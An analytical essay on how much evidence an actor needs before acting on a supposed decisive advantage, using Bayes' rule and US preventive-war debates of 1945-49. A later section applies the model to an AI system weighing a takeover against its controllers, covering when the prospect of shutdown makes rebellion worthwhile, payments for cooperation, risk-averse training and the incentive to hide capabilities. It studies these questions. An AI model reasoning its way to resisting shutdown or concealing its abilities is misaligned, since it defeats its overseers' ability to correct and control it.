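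### How much evidence the threshold demands

An actor can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a piece of evidence should raise its confidence in a claim. It multiplies the odds it gave the claim beforehand by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an actor starts with a 5% chance that it holds a decisive advantage, or odds of 1 to 19. The 5% is illustrative, but a low figure is sensible because no state has ever dominated all the others. The actor then gets a result, perhaps from a large exercise, that is ten times as likely if the advantage is real as if it isn't. The odds become 10 to 19, or a probability of 34%. To reach 96%, or odds of 24 to 1, all its evidence combined, including that result, would have to be 456 (24 × 19) times as likely if the advantage is real.

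| Combined strength of the evidence | Probability that the advantage is real |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10 times likelier if real | 34% |
| 19 times | 50% |
| 100 times | 84% |
| 456 times | 96% |
| 1,000 times | 98% |

A frightened actor with a 50% threshold could act on evidence with a Bayes factor of 19, about 1/24 of what the secure actor needs.

A factor of 456 is harder to reach when reports share a source. Three reports with a factor of ten each would give 1,000 if they were independent, and the actor should then be about 98% confident. But if three agencies all rely on the same informer inside the rival's defence ministry, the second and third reports add almost nothing once the actor has read the first, because those agencies would have written the same thing whether the informer was right or wrong. Their factors are close to one, so the actor should be only about 34% confident.

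The actor should weigh each new report by how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the reports it has already seen. Suppose that, if the advantage is not real, there is still a 1% chance that one shared error or a single deception would make every report favourable. All the reports together can then multiply the odds that the advantage is real by at most 100, because the probability of favourable reports when it is real cannot exceed 1. An actor that starts at 5% confidence can never get past about 84%, even with a thousand reports. To reach 96%, it would have to show that the chance of such an error or deception was below about one in 456. It would learn more from a single source that could not share the informer's mistakes than from a hundred reports that could.

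### What American officials knew, 1945 to 1949

The United States faced this decision during its atomic monopoly, from August 1945 to August 1949.

Few American officials knew how many atomic bombs the country had. When the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the weapons, reported to President Truman in April 1947, the stockpile probably held the parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the commission, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer.

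The armed forces did not hold the bombs either. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) describes a July 1948 meeting at which the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to hand the bombs over to the military. Forrestal argued, among other things, that the people who would use the weapon could gain familiarity and confidence only by handling it constantly, which was an admission that they did not yet have either.

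Planners had a clearer idea of what an attack would do, and it was discouraging. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that they saw the atomic bomb as a faster way to do what bombers had done to Germany and Japan, wrecking the enemy's industry until it could no longer fight. In 1949 the Harmon Report estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but would not appreciably weaken the public's will, and might even strengthen it. Other studies found that Soviet troops could easily overrun much of Western Europe. Like other forecasts of the time, these were untested, but they gave American leaders little reason to think that bombing would make Moscow obey.

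Officials also did not know how long the monopoly would last. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need around twenty years to match the American bomb. It took four years. Other officials and scientists had expected it to be quicker, but a president who trusted Bush and Groves would have thought he had far more time than he did.

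### The case for preventive war

Several senior figures still wanted the United States to consider attacking first. In December 1947, a board of officers and scientists that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini reported that an enemy could launch a devastating surprise attack. The board called offensive measures "the only generally effective means of defense" and wanted a new definition of aggression that would let the country strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider the change and acknowledged that the decision was political. In a secret 1948 memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had served on the board as an adviser, strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons.

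Others argued publicly for preventive war in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended it in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him. Around the same time the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in Boston that America should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

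In Gentile's account, these men argued mainly from the danger of waiting. In 1947 General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat without warning. In the formula's terms, he was claiming that S was very low, which would justify an attack even if success was far from certain. This helps explain why Anderson and Matthews spoke up when they did. The Soviet bomb made an American attack less likely to succeed, but it also made waiting look worse, and the threshold for attacking can fall faster than the chance of success.

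### Doubt about success and refusal to try

Preventive war never became American policy. The official policy was to contain the Soviet Union, and Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In Gentile's view, preventive war was not adopted partly because of unanswered questions, such as whether Soviet threats or a Soviet bomb would justify an attack, and partly because of the ideal that America should not strike first.

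Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs attribute later ideas about deterrence to the 1940s, when planners were preparing to win a war. Wellerstein relies on earlier evidence, the diary of Atomic Energy Commission chairman David Lilienthal. In May 1948 Lilienthal told Truman that new tests had produced bombs up to nearly twice as powerful as the first one, and that the country would have more of them. Truman wearily said this was "enough to wipe out a good part of the world", and that he never wanted to order their use again. In July Truman told Forrestal's delegation that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet he would not hand the weapons over.

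Lilienthal opposed Forrestal's request, so he had a motive to notice remarks that favoured his own side. But he wrote them down the same evening, and they fit what Truman did. The remarks also suggest that doubt about whether an attack would work was not the only reason for American restraint. If it had been, better and more numerous bombs should have made Truman more willing to use them, but they seem to have troubled him more. Still, he told military leaders that September that he would use the bomb if it became necessary.

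A leader who is horrified by what victory would require will give it a lower value in the formula. If Truman rated a successful preventive war at 50 and not acting at 60, the threshold would be 960/950, or 101%, and no evidence about Soviet defences could have persuaded him to attack. He would have decided against it even without the Harmon Report. Historians therefore can't infer from American restraint that officials thought an attack would fail. The planners' estimates are better evidence of that, and they suggest that a president without Truman's scruples would also have had good reason to hesitate.

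At a reception in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would pull "an atomic bomb" out of his hip pocket, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. A remark at a party is weak evidence of whether threats would have worked, but it shows that within weeks of Hiroshima a senior official had thought of using the atomic monopoly to get compliance.

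### An AI system weighing a bid for power

The actor could also be an AI system whose goals conflict with those of the people who control it. Goldstein analyses a possible war between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He sets aside dramatically stronger systems because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and explaining such a one-sided conflict doesn't require a theory of war.

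Within that range, he thinks the outcome would be unusually hard to predict. No such war has happened, and biological or chemical weapons may have no effect on machines. AI systems also often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training. Most of these difficulties would affect the AI system's forecast as much as a human's. It might know its own abilities better than its developers do, but it would have to guess how people would respond and whether an apparent opportunity was a trap. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that an AI in training would probably realise that any seeming chance to take over might be a test.

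Such a system may gain very little by not acting, because its developers may retrain it or shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a fixed reward at each step until humans switch it off and discounts future rewards by 1% a step. If the chance of shutdown is also 1% a step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps' reward, and seizing control is worth 99 steps' reward minus any losses from the confrontation. Saklakov concludes that the AI gains from confrontation if those losses are below about 49 steps' reward.

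But Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If it can fail, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the threshold formula applies. The table assumes that the AI loses nothing just by making the attempt.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating, in steps' reward | Chance of success the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

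An AI that expects its developers to shut it down soon is in much the same position as a state that fears decline, and might gamble on a 10% chance of success. Human caution can therefore backfire, because people who become worried about an AI have good reason to make shutdown more likely, and an AI that expects this needs less confidence before it resists. Rendall and colleagues note that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

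Offering the AI something for cooperating can raise its threshold. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they gain from trade and have more to lose. Forethought considers paying them directly. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe would dissuade it. If its developers have trained it to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to it than the one before, a tiny offer may be enough. In Forethought's example, such an AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything.

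An AI like this would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was higher than, roughly, the chance that people would keep their promise. If it is 99% sure of a large enough payment, it will rebel only if it is more than 99% sure of success. Forethought accepts that payments would not restrain an AI powerful enough to be almost certain of winning. An overconfident AI would also be dangerous, because it would rebel whenever it wrongly believed it was certain to win.

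Experiments suggest that developers can instil some of this caution. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to act out a written description of a risk-averse character. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best character-trained versions of two models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions of the same models trained on worked examples. Worked examples did as well or better on the other two models, and one of the character-trained models became too cautious. The choices involved hypothetical payoffs, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real chance of escaping control.

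A reader replying to Forethought asked whether cautious AI systems would wait until nobody could stop them, depriving people of the warning a failed rebellion would give. The reply was that paying an AI to reveal its bad intentions would give the same warning without the damage. That works only if the AI expects to gain more by confessing than by waiting for its chances to improve.

Goldstein's critics attack other parts of the argument. A commenter on the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objects that the paper assumes an AI that can negotiate, when the danger may be more like a hurricane. The objection is strongest for the very powerful systems that Goldstein excludes. A less powerful system that plans ahead would still have to weigh its chances, even if it never communicated with anyone.

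Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, criticizes research of this kind for comparing peace only with war. An AI strong enough to win a war might get what it wants by bargaining, and people could end up worse off than before AI existed even if no one fights. Mohseni also argues that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has reason to hide its abilities whatever its goals are. Human leaders would then have a poor estimate of the AI's chances when they most needed a good one.

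Mohseni cites an opposing argument by Matthew Barnett, that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. In the formula, W is then only slightly higher than S. If dominance is worth 100 to an AI, peaceful coexistence 99 and failure −900, it needs a 99.9% chance of success to justify acting. Mohseni replies that this depends on the AI's goals. An AI that could always use more land and energy would gain a great deal from taking everything, and the gap between W and S would grow with its abilities. Nobody yet knows how to check which kind of goals a future system has. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) concludes that even a stronger, acquisitive AI cooperates while people can credibly punish misbehaviour, a safeguard that depends less on the AI's goals. Punishment lowers the value of failure and so raises the chance of success the AI needs, but it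 stops working once the AI is sure that nobody can carry it out.

### Missing a real advantage

With a high threshold, an actor will sometimes have a decisive advantage and not use it. Suppose the leaders who need to be 96% sure are only 90% sure, and their estimate is well calibrated. They should hold back, even though they would have won in nine out of ten such cases. Ten attempts would bring, on average, nine gains of 100 and one loss of 900, for a total of zero, while holding back all ten times would be worth 600.

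An actor loses more by holding back if a victory would have prevented something terrible. The advocates of preventive war believed it would. The Cold War ended without the surprise attack they feared, so they now seem to have been too pessimistic, although the world may have been lucky. Their case shows how much the decision depends on S, which an actor can observe no better than it can observe its chance of success.

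An actor can often keep gathering evidence while it waits, but it can't undo a failed strike. However, waiting helps only if the lead lasts long enough for the actor to finish checking. If a rival catches up first, the actor will never reach the certainty it requires, even if its advantage was real.
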